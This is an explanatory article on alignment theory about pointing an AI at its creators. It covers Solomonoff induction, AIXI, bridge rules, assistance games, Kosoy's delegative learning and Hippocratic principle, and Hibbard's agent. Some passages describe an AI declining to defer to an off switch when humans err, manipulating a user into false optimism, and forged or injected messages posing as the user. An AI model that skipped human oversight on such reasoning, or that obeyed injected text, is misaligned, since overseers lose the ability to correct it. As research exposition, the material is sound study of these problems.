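# Pointing an AI at its creators by induction from a description of its hardware

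## Goals that refer to people instead of listing values

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the goals people intend. A designer can specify a goal by listing things to bring about or by writing a formula that scores outcomes. Another way is to write a description that picks out certain people and have the system pursue whatever those people want. A *creator pointer* is a goal specification of this second kind that picks out the AI's own makers or users. Much of the theory comes from Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher whose proposals on the subject go back to 2014.

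A parent writing a will can leave a house to "Anna" or to "my eldest child". The name refers to Anna whatever happens, while the description refers to whoever turns out to fit it, and the executor has to find that person. The parent can write the description before having any children. But it can cause problems that a name would avoid, since an unknown older half-sibling may appear, the family may disagree about whether a stepchild counts, or somebody may forge a birth certificate. If the parent also asks the executor to run the house as the eldest child would wish, the executor must find out what the child wants as well as who the child is.

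A creator pointer has the same attraction and the same weaknesses. The designers don't have to settle what is good or know their own values in much detail, but they do have to write a description that a machine can use to find the right people. A name alone isn't enough, because a program can't connect the string "Anna" to a person unless its model of the world links the two. So the description has to start from something the designers can state exactly, and the best candidate is the computer itself. Its engineers know its memory, update rules, inputs and outputs, and a formal statement of these is a *hardware description*. The AI works out which universes could contain such a machine, looks in them for the agents who caused the machine to exist, and adopts what those agents want.

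### Utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. An agent that is unsure what its actions will lead to weighs each outcome by its probability and picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid a)\, u(w)$$

Here $w$ ranges over outcomes and $u$ is the utility function. A 90% chance of utility 10, with a 10% chance of utility 0, has an expected utility of 9, so it beats a guaranteed utility of 8.

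When designers write values into an AI directly, they choose $u$ before the machine is switched on. With a creator pointer, $u$ is one of the things the AI has to find out. Let $h$ range over hypotheses about the universe, and let $c(h)$ stand for whoever made the AI if $h$ is true. The AI then maximises something like

$$\sum_{h} P(h)\; E\big[\,u_{c(h)} \mid h, a\,\big]$$

(Different people's utilities have no common unit, a difficulty the formula leaves unresolved.) The AI's uncertainty about its makers is now uncertainty about its goal. A wrong belief about the weather makes an AI waste some effort, but a wrong belief about $c(h)$ may lead it to work very competently for the wrong people. Whom the AI works for therefore depends heavily on $P(h)$, the probability it gives to each hypothesis.

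### Hypotheses as programs

Theorists in this area usually take a hypothesis to be a computer program that prints the data the agent receives. Before any data come in, a *simplicity prior* gives a program $h$ of length $\ell(h)$ bits a weight of about

$$2^{-\ell(h)}$$

The weight halves with each added bit because it matches the chance of writing a particular program by coin tosses, one per bit. For a program of $n$ bits, that chance is $2^{-n}$. To keep the weights from adding up to more than 1, the programming language must not allow any valid program to be the beginning of another.

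Suppose exactly three programs fit everything the AI has seen so far, and they are 100, 103 and 110 bits long. Their weights are tiny (about $8 \times 10^{-31}$ for the 100-bit program), but only the ratios matter. Dividing by the largest weight gives 1, 1/8 and 1/1024, which add up to about 1.126. The 100-bit program therefore gets about 88.8% of the probability, the 103-bit program 11.1%, and the 110-bit program 0.09%. If the next observation contradicts only the 100-bit program, the 103-bit program's probability rises to about 99.2%.

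The standard simplicity prior is the universal prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It covers every program for a universal machine, which can imitate any other computer. The probability that the data begin with a string $x$ is roughly the sum of $2^{-\ell(p)}$ over all programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) derives a strong guarantee for mixtures of this kind in a few lines. The guarantee concerns log loss, a penalty that grows as a forecaster gives less probability to what actually happens. On any sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any one forecaster inside it by at most a constant, the negative logarithm of that forecaster's starting weight. For example, a forecaster with a starting weight of $2^{-110}$ can beat the mixture by at most 110 bits, however long the sequence.

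No computer can calculate the universal prior. An argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1963 explains why. For any computable forecaster, we can build a sequence that it never learns to predict. At each step, we run the forecaster and then write down a bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. A computer can follow this recipe, so the sequence is computable. Solomonoff's method learns every computable sequence, so no computer can carry it out exactly. A computer can only approach the method's predictions through successive guesses, and it can never tell how close it has come.

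Sterkenburg disputes the claim, often made by advocates of the universal prior, that it justifies Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer simpler explanations. The guarantee holds because every hypothesis in the class gets positive weight, and the same predictors can be defined without giving short programs a special role. Program length also depends on the choice of universal machine, and two choices can assign the same sequence probabilities that differ by an arbitrarily large factor. Computable approximations, the only versions anyone could run, lose the guarantee.

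This criticism is more serious for a creator pointer than for forecasting. A forecaster with a poor prior makes only a bounded amount of error before the data outweigh the prior. But two programs can print identical data forever and still differ in what happens inside them, including who built the AI, so no observation can distinguish them. If one is three bits shorter, the prior makes it eight times as likely, and no data will change that ratio. A different universal machine might have made the other program shorter. For the same reason, there is also a worry that a simplicity prior may favour universes whose inhabitants simulate the AI in order to steer it.

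### AIXI and the missing machine

The best-known agent built on the universal prior is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It is a mathematical ideal, and Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives it in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

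The formula is easiest to read from the right. The agent acts in cycles numbered 1 to $m$. In cycle $k$ it takes an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. Each $q$ is a program for a possible environment, and $U$ is the universal machine that runs it. The last sum adds up the simplicity weights of all the programs that output that string of observations and rewards when given the agent's actions. The square bracket adds up the rewards still to come. The alternating maxima and sums represent planning through cycle $m$. Each maximum selects the best action, and each sum averages over the observations and rewards that could follow. Since the weights come from the universal prior, AIXI too is computable only in the limit.

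AIXI is the standard example of a *Cartesian agent*, one that stands outside the world and interacts with it only through input and output channels. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) repeat a common comparison of AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't suppose that the game is computing the player. Nothing that happens on the screen can overwrite how the player chooses, and likewise nothing in AIXI's environment can overwrite its policy.

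A program $q$ takes in actions from outside and returns observations and rewards, but it doesn't contain whatever computes the actions. It may well contain a laboratory, some engineers and a metal box with a camera on top, if that is the shortest way to predict the camera's images, and AIXI could learn from such a program that the engineers built the box. But $q$ can't express that the box chooses the actions. An instruction to serve "whoever built you" would therefore fail, because nothing in $q$ is identified as "you". More computing power wouldn't help, since AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers and so can't be part of one.

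The problem is worse because the agent's history begins at cycle 1, and everything in the formalism refers to what the agent does and perceives from then on. Kosoy and Appel write in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) that "for a cartesian agent the question of origins is meaningless." Their example is evolution. People count the theory's explanation of their existence in its favour, and then use the theory to predict, for instance, that heavy use of antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. A Cartesian agent takes its own existence as an axiom, so explaining it doesn't count in a theory's favour. Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) restates the point in terms of evidence. If hypothesis A makes the agent's existence more likely than hypothesis B does, that ought to favour A, but it is unclear how a Cartesian agent could use this fact. Pointing an AI at its creators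 depends on this kind of inference.

Several theorists have tried to include the agent in its own world model. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant, joint AIXI, that applies the universal prior to the whole record of actions and percepts together, so that the same rules have to explain both. They prove that in an environment that echoes each action back, there is some sequence of actions on which the joint model never properly learns the echo, though nobody knows whether the agent would ever act that way. A rescaled version does learn every deterministic computable environment. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) go further in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, where each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent's own policy. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, and can treat its own choices as evidence about what similar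 agents will do.

This is part of what a creator pointer requires, because the hypothesis now includes the agent's behaviour. But the hypothesis is still a probability distribution over turns of action and percept, starting with the first turn, and it need not specify where in the universe the machine is or what was there before it.

### Bridge rules

*Naturalized induction* is induction by an agent that treats its own computation as part of the physical world. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2022), *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy credits the name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The main obstacle is that physics describes particles and fields, while an agent's data come as pixels or sounds. A *bridge rule* is the part of a hypothesis that matches physical events to the agent's observations and actions.

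*Building Phenomenological Bridges*, an essay Rob Bensinger wrote up from Eliezer Yudkowsky's notes, introduces the idea with an imaginary agent called Cai. Cai sees a sequence of cyan, yellow and magenta in groups of four (CYYM, CYYY, CYCM, CYYY) and has to predict what comes next. It supposes that it is the black tile in the middle of a three-by-three grid, that every tile is white, black or gray, and that the four colours in each group show the tiles to its south, west, north and east. Two hypotheses fit the data.

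Under Hypothesis A, the bridge rule is simple: black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow, and gray tiles look magenta. The physics is more complicated. Neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile between a white tile and a gray one turns black, and a black tile between two white tiles turns white unless it touches a third white tile. Under Hypothesis B, the physics has only one law, that neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades, but the bridge rule has an exception: a gray tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black. So the northern cyan in the third group is a black tile according to A, and a gray tile that Cai misperceives according to B.

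The two hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen so far but predict different later observations. A prior that counts only the bits needed to describe the physics would favour B, while one that requires simple bridge rules would favour A. The essay warns against both extremes. If the bridge rules were unrestricted, an agent could explain all its experience by a universe consisting of one apricot, with a separate rule tying each atom to some complex experience. If they were too restricted, the agent would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own mental states.

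In the real world, the bridge has to lead from something like a quantum wavefunction to the pixel values of one particular camera, and Kosoy and Appel think it probably takes more bits to write down than the laws of physics do. This is a problem for a simplicity prior, which was appealing because the true hypothesis should be short. The bridge also leads to odd beliefs. Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera. "All pixels black" is very short when written in terms of the agent's inputs, so a Cartesian agent can add "and when that happens, a constant of nature changes" to its physics with few extra bits. If the addition takes 20 bits, the amended theory starts out with about a millionth of the weight of the original, which is a lot for the idea that a towel can alter physics. The same amendment would be enormously long in a description of the universe that gives no special place to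 this camera.

One can reply that a long bridge rule adds only a limited amount of error. By the guarantee above, a thousand extra bits of bridge rule add at most a thousand bits of prediction error in total, and a good learner gets through that quickly. Kosoy and Appel answer that practical learning algorithms often do much worse than this ideal. In their example, an agent wins a reward by entering the right password of $n$ digits. The password takes only a few bits per digit to write down, but the number of guesses the agent needs grows exponentially with $n$. They add that rare mistakes can be important. The original reply has some force where only prediction matters. It is weak for a creator pointer, because the agent must have found the right machine in the right universe, and good predictions don't guarantee that.

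A single black tile is far too simple to carry out Cai's reasoning, so either the reasoning happens somewhere outside the grid, or the grid is a poor picture of Cai's world. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* concludes that an agent also needs bridges between its experiences and the hardware that produces them. Even an internal reading of how much memory is in use counts as evidence, since it shows that the universe contains a copy of the agent with at least that much memory. The essay advises designers against hard-coding the link from hardware to physics, because they aren't certain of the physics themselves and the hardware may change. A hardware description suits this advice fairly well because it specifies what the machine computes but not what it is made of.

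In Kosoy's own approach, as described in the interview with Filan, a hypothesis describes the universe without giving any observer a special position. The agent knows its own source code and searches the hypothesised universe for places where that code is running. If the agent lives in that universe, it should expect to see the inputs the code receives there. Kosoy and Appel made this search precise with the bridge transform, an operation that takes a hypothesis about a universe and returns which facts about computations that universe physically realises.

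### The four steps

Any creator pointer that starts from a hardware description has to get through four steps.

1. Describe the machine. The designers write down its memory, update rules, inputs and outputs in a formal language. If the description is too loose, many unrelated objects will fit it; if it is too strict, a replaced memory chip could leave the AI with no match at all.

2. Find the machine in a universe. For each hypothesis the AI has to decide whether anything there fits the description, and where. AIXI fails at this point, because its hypotheses contain nothing that counts as AIXI.

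3. Identify its makers. A great many things contribute to a computer's existence, among them chip designers, programmers, investors, the programmers' grandparents and the supply of copper. The pointer needs a criterion that separates agents from mere causes and then says which agents count.

4. Read off what they want. People don't carry a utility function that one could copy out. The AI has to infer it from what they do, or from the way their minds work, while allowing for the fact that people make mistakes.

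The AI carries out steps 2 to 4 separately in every universe it takes seriously, so it ends up with a weighted collection of possible masters. Suppose the 100-bit program in the earlier example contains one group of makers and the 103-bit program contains another. Even an AI that makes no errors will give 88.8% of the weight to the first group's wishes and 11.1% to the second's.

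## When the user is whoever sits at the controls

Most work on serving people's wishes skips the hard steps of finding the machine in a universe and then finding its makers. Instead, the designers decide in advance whom the AI works for. They may give one person a labelled input, a turn at a shared keyboard or a named role in a conversation, so the AI only has to learn what that person wants. This is much easier to build and analyse, but the description now picks out a position instead of a person, and someone else may occupy that position later.

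### Assistance games

An assistance game is a decision problem with two players, a human and an AI. Both pursue the human's goal, but only the human knows what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the simplest version, known as CIRL. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers which rewards would explain a person's behaviour. A robot that adopted those rewards might watch a person get coffee every morning and start trying to get coffee for itself.

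A CIRL game begins by randomly drawing a world state $s$ and a parameter $\theta$ that encodes the human's preferences. Both players know the odds of the draw, but only the human sees $\theta$. At each step the human takes an action $a^H$, the robot takes an action $a^R$, and both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, so the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning. Nobody has to program either behaviour separately.

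In one of the paper's examples, a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot sees them and then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, a slight preference for staples. A human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples will guess that $\theta$ is well below one half and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. The human should therefore give up 0.02 and make one of each. Counting both the human's and the robot's items, all staples are worth $92(1-\theta)$, all paperclips $92\theta$, and an even mix 51, so the even mix is best whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated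 a navigation task with 500 random settings of the preferences, and found that robots learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations that earned the most reward.

The robot also has a reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot with a plan whose value to the human, $U$, it doesn't know. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. A rational human allows the plan only if $U$ is at least 0, so waiting is worth

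$$E[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\, 0)$$

and the right-hand side is the best the robot can do without asking. Suppose the plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and waiting is worth 8.

The advantage shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability $e$, waiting is worth $8 - 12e$, so this robot should go ahead without asking if $e$ is above one third. A robot that is certain about $U$ has no reason to defer to anyone who might err. The paper gives the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

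This reasoning depends on the switch carrying information about $U$. If only lightning could trip it, at random and regardless of the plan's quality, the robot would gain nothing by waiting. The game assumes that a human with the right preferences operates the switch, and the robot never has to check. It also leaves open how to infer preferences when several sets would explain the same behaviour.

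*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that the standard method for computing exact solutions takes time exponential in the number of available actions, which limits it to very small problems, and that the method's answer is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. In an interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell described assistance games as primarily a tool for analysis. On this view, merely designing a present-day system as the solution to such a game wouldn't do much to reduce existential risk.

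### Sharing one keyboard

In CIRL, the human and the robot each have their own actions. In the delegative setting of Kosoy (2019), *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, they share one set of controls, as if a person and a program could both type on the same keyboard. At each step the AI either acts or hands over to the person for a turn. If it hands over, it sees what the person does and what happens next. Kosoy calls the person the advisor and treats handing over as one more action, written $\bot$.

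The advisor is there because of traps, which are irreversible mistakes. Suppose action $a$ gives a reward of 1 every round, while action $b$ leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't find out safely, so no algorithm does well in both. Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees either assume there are no traps or let the agent fall into them during training.

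Kosoy's advisor only has to avoid every trap and have, in every situation, at least a small probability of choosing an action that is best in the long run. The AI keeps a list of hypotheses, each covering both the environment and the advisor's habits, and drops those that become too improbable. It picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and plans for a while as if it were true. Before each move, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never make that move. If one does, the move could be a trap, so the AI lets the advisor act instead.

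Kosoy proves that such an AI loses little compared with a perfect policy and rarely needs to hand over. If the AI plans 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on the number of handovers grows only about tenfold, and the bound on average loss per step falls to about a tenth. The proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

The AI in that paper already receives the reward. In an earlier essay, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy deals with the harder case in which only the advisor knows what is valuable, which makes the setting a special case of CIRL. Kosoy also allows for "corruption", meaning that the advisor stops being a useful guide, for example because somebody sabotages the channel, manipulates the operator or puts a different entity in the operator's place. The guarantee still holds if there is a way to avoid corruption for a long time with little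 loss, and if the advisor is so averse to corruption that it behaves as though the AI would do the worst possible thing from that moment onward. Kosoy admits that this requirement on the advisor is unrealistically strong.

### The Hippocratic principle

A real user may well walk into traps. In 2021, Kosoy, in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a running page of notes, proposed a standard that allows for this. An AI shouldn't make things worse than they would be if the user handled them alone, judged by the user's own beliefs. Kosoy calls this the Hippocratic principle and writes it as

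$$\forall T:\quad E_{\upsilon\sim\zeta}\Big[\big(E_{\pi^u_\upsilon\mu_\upsilon}[V_\upsilon(T)] - E_{\pi^a\mu_\upsilon}[V_\upsilon(T)]\big)_+\Big] \le \epsilon$$

Here $\upsilon$ is a possible universe, $\zeta$ is the AI's prior over universes, and $\mu_\upsilon$ is the environment in universe $\upsilon$. The user's policy there is $\pi^u_\upsilon$, the AI's policy is $\pi^a$, and $V_\upsilon(T)$ is how good things look to the user when event $T$ occurs. The first term inside the brackets is the value the user would reach alone, and the second is the value with the AI at the controls. The small plus sign replaces negative numbers with 0, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance.

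Because of the plus sign, gains in one universe can't offset losses in another. Suppose two universes are equally likely, and the AI raises the user's chance of success by 40 percentage points in one and lowers it by 20 in the other. The user gains 10 points on average. But in the formula the gain counts as zero and the 20-point loss is weighted by one half, so this AI fails unless $\epsilon$ is at least 0.1. The condition must also hold for every $T$, so a later recovery can't offset an earlier loss.

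An AI that always hands over control trivially satisfies the principle but is useless. Kosoy's example of something better is Hippocratic timeline-driven learning. The user has a task that either succeeds or fails, such as building a defence against a hostile AI, and keeps reporting how likely they are to succeed or fail by various times if they carry on alone. The AI watches and learns to predict what the user would do and what they would report afterwards. Choosing whatever leads to the most optimistic reports would be dangerous, because the AI may have easier ways to make the user optimistic than helping them.

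A commenter on Kosoy's page illustrates the danger with a pot brownie. If the user eats it, they will feel much more confident about the task and be much less likely to complete it. Suppose they now give themselves a 99% chance of success and are right to do so. Then the chance that they would eat the brownie of their own accord can't be much above 1%, because eating it would probably ruin the task. The AI draws five courses of action at random from its model of what the user might do, and takes the one that it expects to produce the most confidence. The brownie wins whenever it comes up. With a 1% chance on each draw, it comes up at least once in five draws with probability

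$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%$$

The risk has risen from 1% to at most 5%. In at least 95% of cases, the AI picks the most promising of five sober options.

Kosoy replied that this is about right. But the trade is a bad one if the brownie accounts for the whole 1%, because the user would fail 1% of the time alone and 4.9% of the time with help. It is worthwhile only if the AI can foresee most failures. For example, if the brownie accounts for 0.1% and ordinary mistakes for 0.9%, the AI can avoid nearly all the mistakes while the brownie risk rises to 0.5%, so the total risk falls by about half.

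Kosoy points out a more serious difficulty in the same reply. People want help with tasks that they would probably fail at alone. If a user gives themselves a 20% chance of success, the other 80% could consist largely of corruption, and five times 80% is more than 100%, so it sets no limit. The user therefore reports a timeline, because somebody who expects to fail in the end usually doesn't expect to fail in the next hour. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, a plain-language account by Steven Byrnes, includes a sample report with a 0.01% chance of success within the hour, a 0.01% chance of failure, and a 99.98% chance of still being at work.

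The AI draws five samples of what the user might do over the next hour and carries out the one with the best predicted report at the end of it. If the user's own policy had a 1% chance of corruption within the hour, the chance is now at most 5%, so a better report at the end is probably genuine. The AI can then do the same for another hour. More generally, if corruption has probability $\epsilon$ under the user's own policy and the AI picks from the best fraction $\phi$ of that policy, the probability is at most $\epsilon/\phi$. Five samples correspond roughly to $\phi = 1/5$. The risk accumulates, and after twenty hours at the full 5%, corruption would be more likely than not. Each hour therefore has to improve the user's prospects by enough to outweigh the risk it adds.

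This method limits the AI to actions the user might plausibly have taken. Kosoy accepts this limit for the sake of safety, and expects that such an AI would play chess much better than its user but worse than an AI free to play any move. Kosoy presents the method as proof that something Hippocratic and useful can exist, but later added that the outline wasn't entirely right and linked to a better version. Byrnes agrees that the system would be safe if its predictions were accurate, but doubts that a predictor good enough to beat the user could work without some planning of its own, perhaps towards the wrong goal.

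### Looking for people inside the model

In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), Hibbard describes an agent that identifies the people it serves as parts of its model of the world, rather than as whoever is at a keyboard. The agent uses the same model to score the state of the world, because an agent that scores its own observations can get a perfect score by tampering with its sensors.

The model is the single program $q$ that best explains the agent's history $h_0$:

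$$\lambda(h_0) = \arg\max_{q}\; P(h_0 \mid q)\, 4^{-|q|}$$

The penalty is a factor of 4 per bit, where Solomonoff's is 2, because Hibbard allows one program to be the beginning of another. Unlike the universal prior, this choice of program is computable. A program that lists every observation in a table fits the history perfectly, and no program longer than that can score better, so the search only has to cover programs up to that length.

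Hibbard splits the work between two agents. The first builds the model and does nothing else. It has to see how people respond to actions, so a number of safe, human-level AI agents interact with them while it watches. The designers then compile an explicit list, $D_0$, of the humans alive at that time, and a second agent acts so as to maximise

$$\frac{1}{|D_0|}\sum_{d \in D_0} f\big(u_d(z')\big)$$

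where $z'$ is a possible future and $u_d(z')$ is the score between 0 and 1 that person $d$ gives it. The function $f$ rises more and more slowly, which makes it more valuable to help people whose scores are low.

The second agent gets these scores by asking the simulated people inside the model. If it asked each person as they would be in the future, it could raise the scores by altering people until they were easy to please. So it lets a simulation of each person as they were when the agent was created explore a simulated future and then asks them to judge it. The list is fixed because the agent could otherwise create new people who were easily satisfied. Hibbard raises the possibility of updating the list later, with its current members judging who is human.

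This is closer to a creator pointer, because the agent's goal refers to people in its model of the world. But the designers still list those people by hand, and the utility function depends on somebody having already matched each name to a part of the learned program. The agent's makers count only as members of the list, with the same weight as everyone else.

### Operators and users of deployed assistants

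Companies that deploy AI assistants define the user by role. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, distinguishes between Anthropic, operators (the businesses and developers who build products on the model) and users (those who talk to the model through these products). Operators usually give instructions in a system prompt, a block of text that comes before the conversation. Because these are roles in a conversation, a developer testing an app can be both operator and user, and another AI can be a user. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, similarly ranks OpenAI's own rules above the developer's instructions, and the developer's above the user's. Both companies want their models to treat instructions found in web pages, files and tool results as information rather than as commands. The software labels each piece of text with its role, and the companies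 train the model how to respond to the labels, so it doesn't have to work out anything about the physical machine or who built it.

### Burglars, drugs and forged messages

Suppose a burglar takes over the keyboard. In an assistance game, "the user" is whoever produces the actions marked $a^H$, so the burglar is now the user. The AI can't represent this change because $\theta$ is fixed for the whole game. It treats the burglar's behaviour as further evidence about the preferences it was already learning, and may serve a mix of two people's preferences. In Kosoy's 2019 paper, "the user" is whatever acts when the AI hands over control, and the guarantee fails if the burglar is willing to enter a trap. A deployed assistant will usually take the burglar for the account's owner, since the messages arrive with the same label.

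Kosoy's other two proposals give a better answer. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, "the user" is the advisor as they were before any corruption. The AI tries to prevent the burglary, but the theory guarantees nothing once it has happened. In timeline-driven learning, "the user" is the person whose uncorrupted judgement the reports are supposed to express, and a takeover counts as failure. With five samples, the AI can make a takeover at most five times as likely as it would otherwise have been. Hibbard's agent doesn't take orders from a keyboard, so it treats the burglar like any other human on the list.

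If the user has been drugged, the right person is at the keyboard, but their actions are a poor guide to what they want. In an assistance game, "the user" still refers to that person, but an AI that doesn't know about the drug will misread their preferences. An AI that does know should defer less, as with the toddler in the car. But an AI that wrongly believes a sober user is drugged will also defer less. For Hibbard's agent, "the user" means each listed person as they were when the agent was created. Drugging them later can't affect the scores, and neither can a sincere change of mind unless the designers let the agent update.

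A user who believes a lie is harder to protect. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, when an advisor has only beliefs about the world, the AI approaches the best policy according to those beliefs, provided that it expects them to be well calibrated. Under the Hippocratic principle, outcomes are also judged by the user's beliefs. Both standards take the user as currently informed, so an AI may do well by either while acting on the lie.

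In the last case, the right person is at the controls, sober and well informed, but somebody else is adding keystrokes. A Cartesian agent knows the user only through its input channel, where a forged keystroke is identical to a real one. For an assistance game, "the user" is therefore whatever sends the signal. Kosoy's theory counts the forgery as corruption, but Kosoy also says that the Hippocratic principle assumes some reliable source of information about the user's policy and preferences, and a good enough forgery removes that source. Hibbard's agent is better placed, because a false picture of a happy person has no value to it if its model includes the forger, but it must have learned that such forgeries happen. Deployed assistants face the same problem when a web page contains text made to look like a message from the user.

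Designers can make forgery harder with a password or a digital signature, but the AI would then treat whoever holds the key as the user. Kosoy has since proposed identifying the user by how close an agent is to the AI in the chain of cause and effect. To do this, the AI must first find itself in the physical world.

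## Inferring an AI's origin from a description of its hardware

In 2014 Kosoy published a series of essays on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and decision theory, under the name Squark (an old account, as Kosoy has since confirmed). The essays contain a formula, which Kosoy called an updateless intelligence metric, that starts with a description of a computer, averages over the processes that might have put a program into it, and scores each program by its consequences. Kosoy wanted to define intelligence for agents that are part of the physical world, and the AI's maker entered the mathematics almost as a by-product.

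### Scoring programs instead of behaviour

Kosoy was building on a measure that Legg and Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It averages the reward an agent can expect over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. AIXI gets the highest possible score. But the measure assumes a Cartesian agent, so thinking uses no resources and no accident can damage the agent.

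Kosoy scores programs written for one particular machine. Running a program on a real machine takes time and gives off heat, and a falling object could crush the machine, so a program's score depends on what would happen if that machine ran it. *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, the first essay to give a workable version, interprets the score as the answer to a programmer's question, "what should I program into my robot?" On this reading, a program is intelligent, relative to some utility function, if loading it would be a good decision.

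The UDT in the title is updateless decision theory. An agent that follows it treats its decision as the output of a computation and chooses the output with the best consequences everywhere that computation matters, judged before it has observed anything. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, for example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks you for \$100. On heads, it gives you \$10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Paying gains you nothing once you have seen tails, but before the toss, a policy of paying is worth \$4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

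### A hardware description that was too exact

The first version of the metric has a single universe with the machine inside it. The hardware description, $N$, might be the rules of a simple abstract computer with some extra registers for its senses. $N$ fixes how the memory changes from step to step and leaves the contents of the sensory registers open. The agent needs some initial confidence in $N$, because nobody can program a machine without at least a guess about how it works. It can't be certain of $N$ either, because machines break. Kosoy's compromise was to give each hypothesis $H$ about the universe the weight

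$$2^{-L(H)}\left(1 - e^{-t(H)/\tau}\right)$$

Here $L(H)$ is the length of the hypothesis in bits, $t(H)$ is the number of steps for which the machine obeys $N$ if $H$ is true, and $\tau$ is roughly how long the designers expect $N$ to hold. If $\tau$ is 1,000 steps, a hypothesis keeps about 1% of its simplicity weight if the machine first breaks a rule at step 10, 63% if it first breaks one after 1,000 steps, and all of it if the machine never breaks one.

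The problem is that $t(H)$ stops increasing at the first violation, however trivial. In Kosoy's example, $N$ describes a human brain at the level of particle physics, and the brain then discovers that it is a computer simulation that models nothing smaller than molecules. The simulation may think just as well as the original, but it violated $N$ at or near the first step. The true hypothesis therefore has almost no weight, and the agent has lost its only grounds for trusting its own mind. Kosoy compares the agent to a Boltzmann brain, a mind that random fluctuations assemble, complete with false memories. A more detailed hardware description makes the agent more vulnerable to this failure.

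Kosoy also found no obvious way to choose $\tau$, and pointed out that the agent ignored universes that didn't contain its machine, since those had no weight. If the machine would exist only when the coin landed tails, this agent would keep the \$100, contrary to the updateless reasoning the metric was supposed to capture.

### Two universes

The second version, from March 2014, removes $\tau$ and separates the machine's rules from the physical world:

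$$I_U(q) = E_T\Big[\,E_D\big[\,E_L[\,U(Y(D)) \mid Q(X(T)) = q\,]\,\big]\;\Big|\;N\,\Big]$$

$X$ is an ideal world in which the machine always obeys $N$, and $Y$ is the physical world, in which a falling anvil can break the machine. Suppose someone is about to load a program into a gardening robot.

| Symbol | Meaning | For the gardening robot |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | The hardware description, as a set of constraints on $X$ | The rules of the robot's computer, with the camera's input left open |
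| $T$ | A random program that generates $X$, with shorter programs more likely | A process that ends with some program in the robot's memory |
| $Q$ and $q$ | $Q$ reads the loaded program off $X$; $q$ is the program to score | "Water the plants" |
| $D$ | A random program that generates $Y$, with shorter programs more likely | The physics of a world that may or may not have a garden |
| $U$ | The utility function, which gives $Y$ a score from 0 to 1 | How well the plants do |
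| $L$ | Uncertainty about what follows logically from what | Whether the plants get watered if $T$ loads "water the plants" |

Each pair of $T$ and $D$ gets an estimate of how good the physical universe would be if $T$ loaded $q$. The score is the average of these estimates.

Both programs start with weights from Solomonoff's universal prior, but only $T$ has to satisfy the hardware description. Suppose the three shortest candidates for $T$ are 45, 50 and 51 bits long. In the 45-bit candidate, a memory cell flips at step 3 without any cause that $N$ allows, so conditioning on $N$ eliminates it. If we ignore longer programs, the other two have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. No such test applies to $D$, so the physical universe may contain the machine, a damaged copy of it, or nothing like it.

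$X$ and $Y$ are connected only because some part of the physical world may carry out the same computation as $T$, at least approximately. No physical signal passes between them. When part of the world does carry out that computation, supposing that $T$ gives a particular output has consequences in $Y$. One reader asked Kosoy to work through the calculation for a real device, such as a thermostat. Kosoy answered that it would be very complicated, partly because the universal prior is uncomputable, and suggested trying a small computable set of hypotheses instead.

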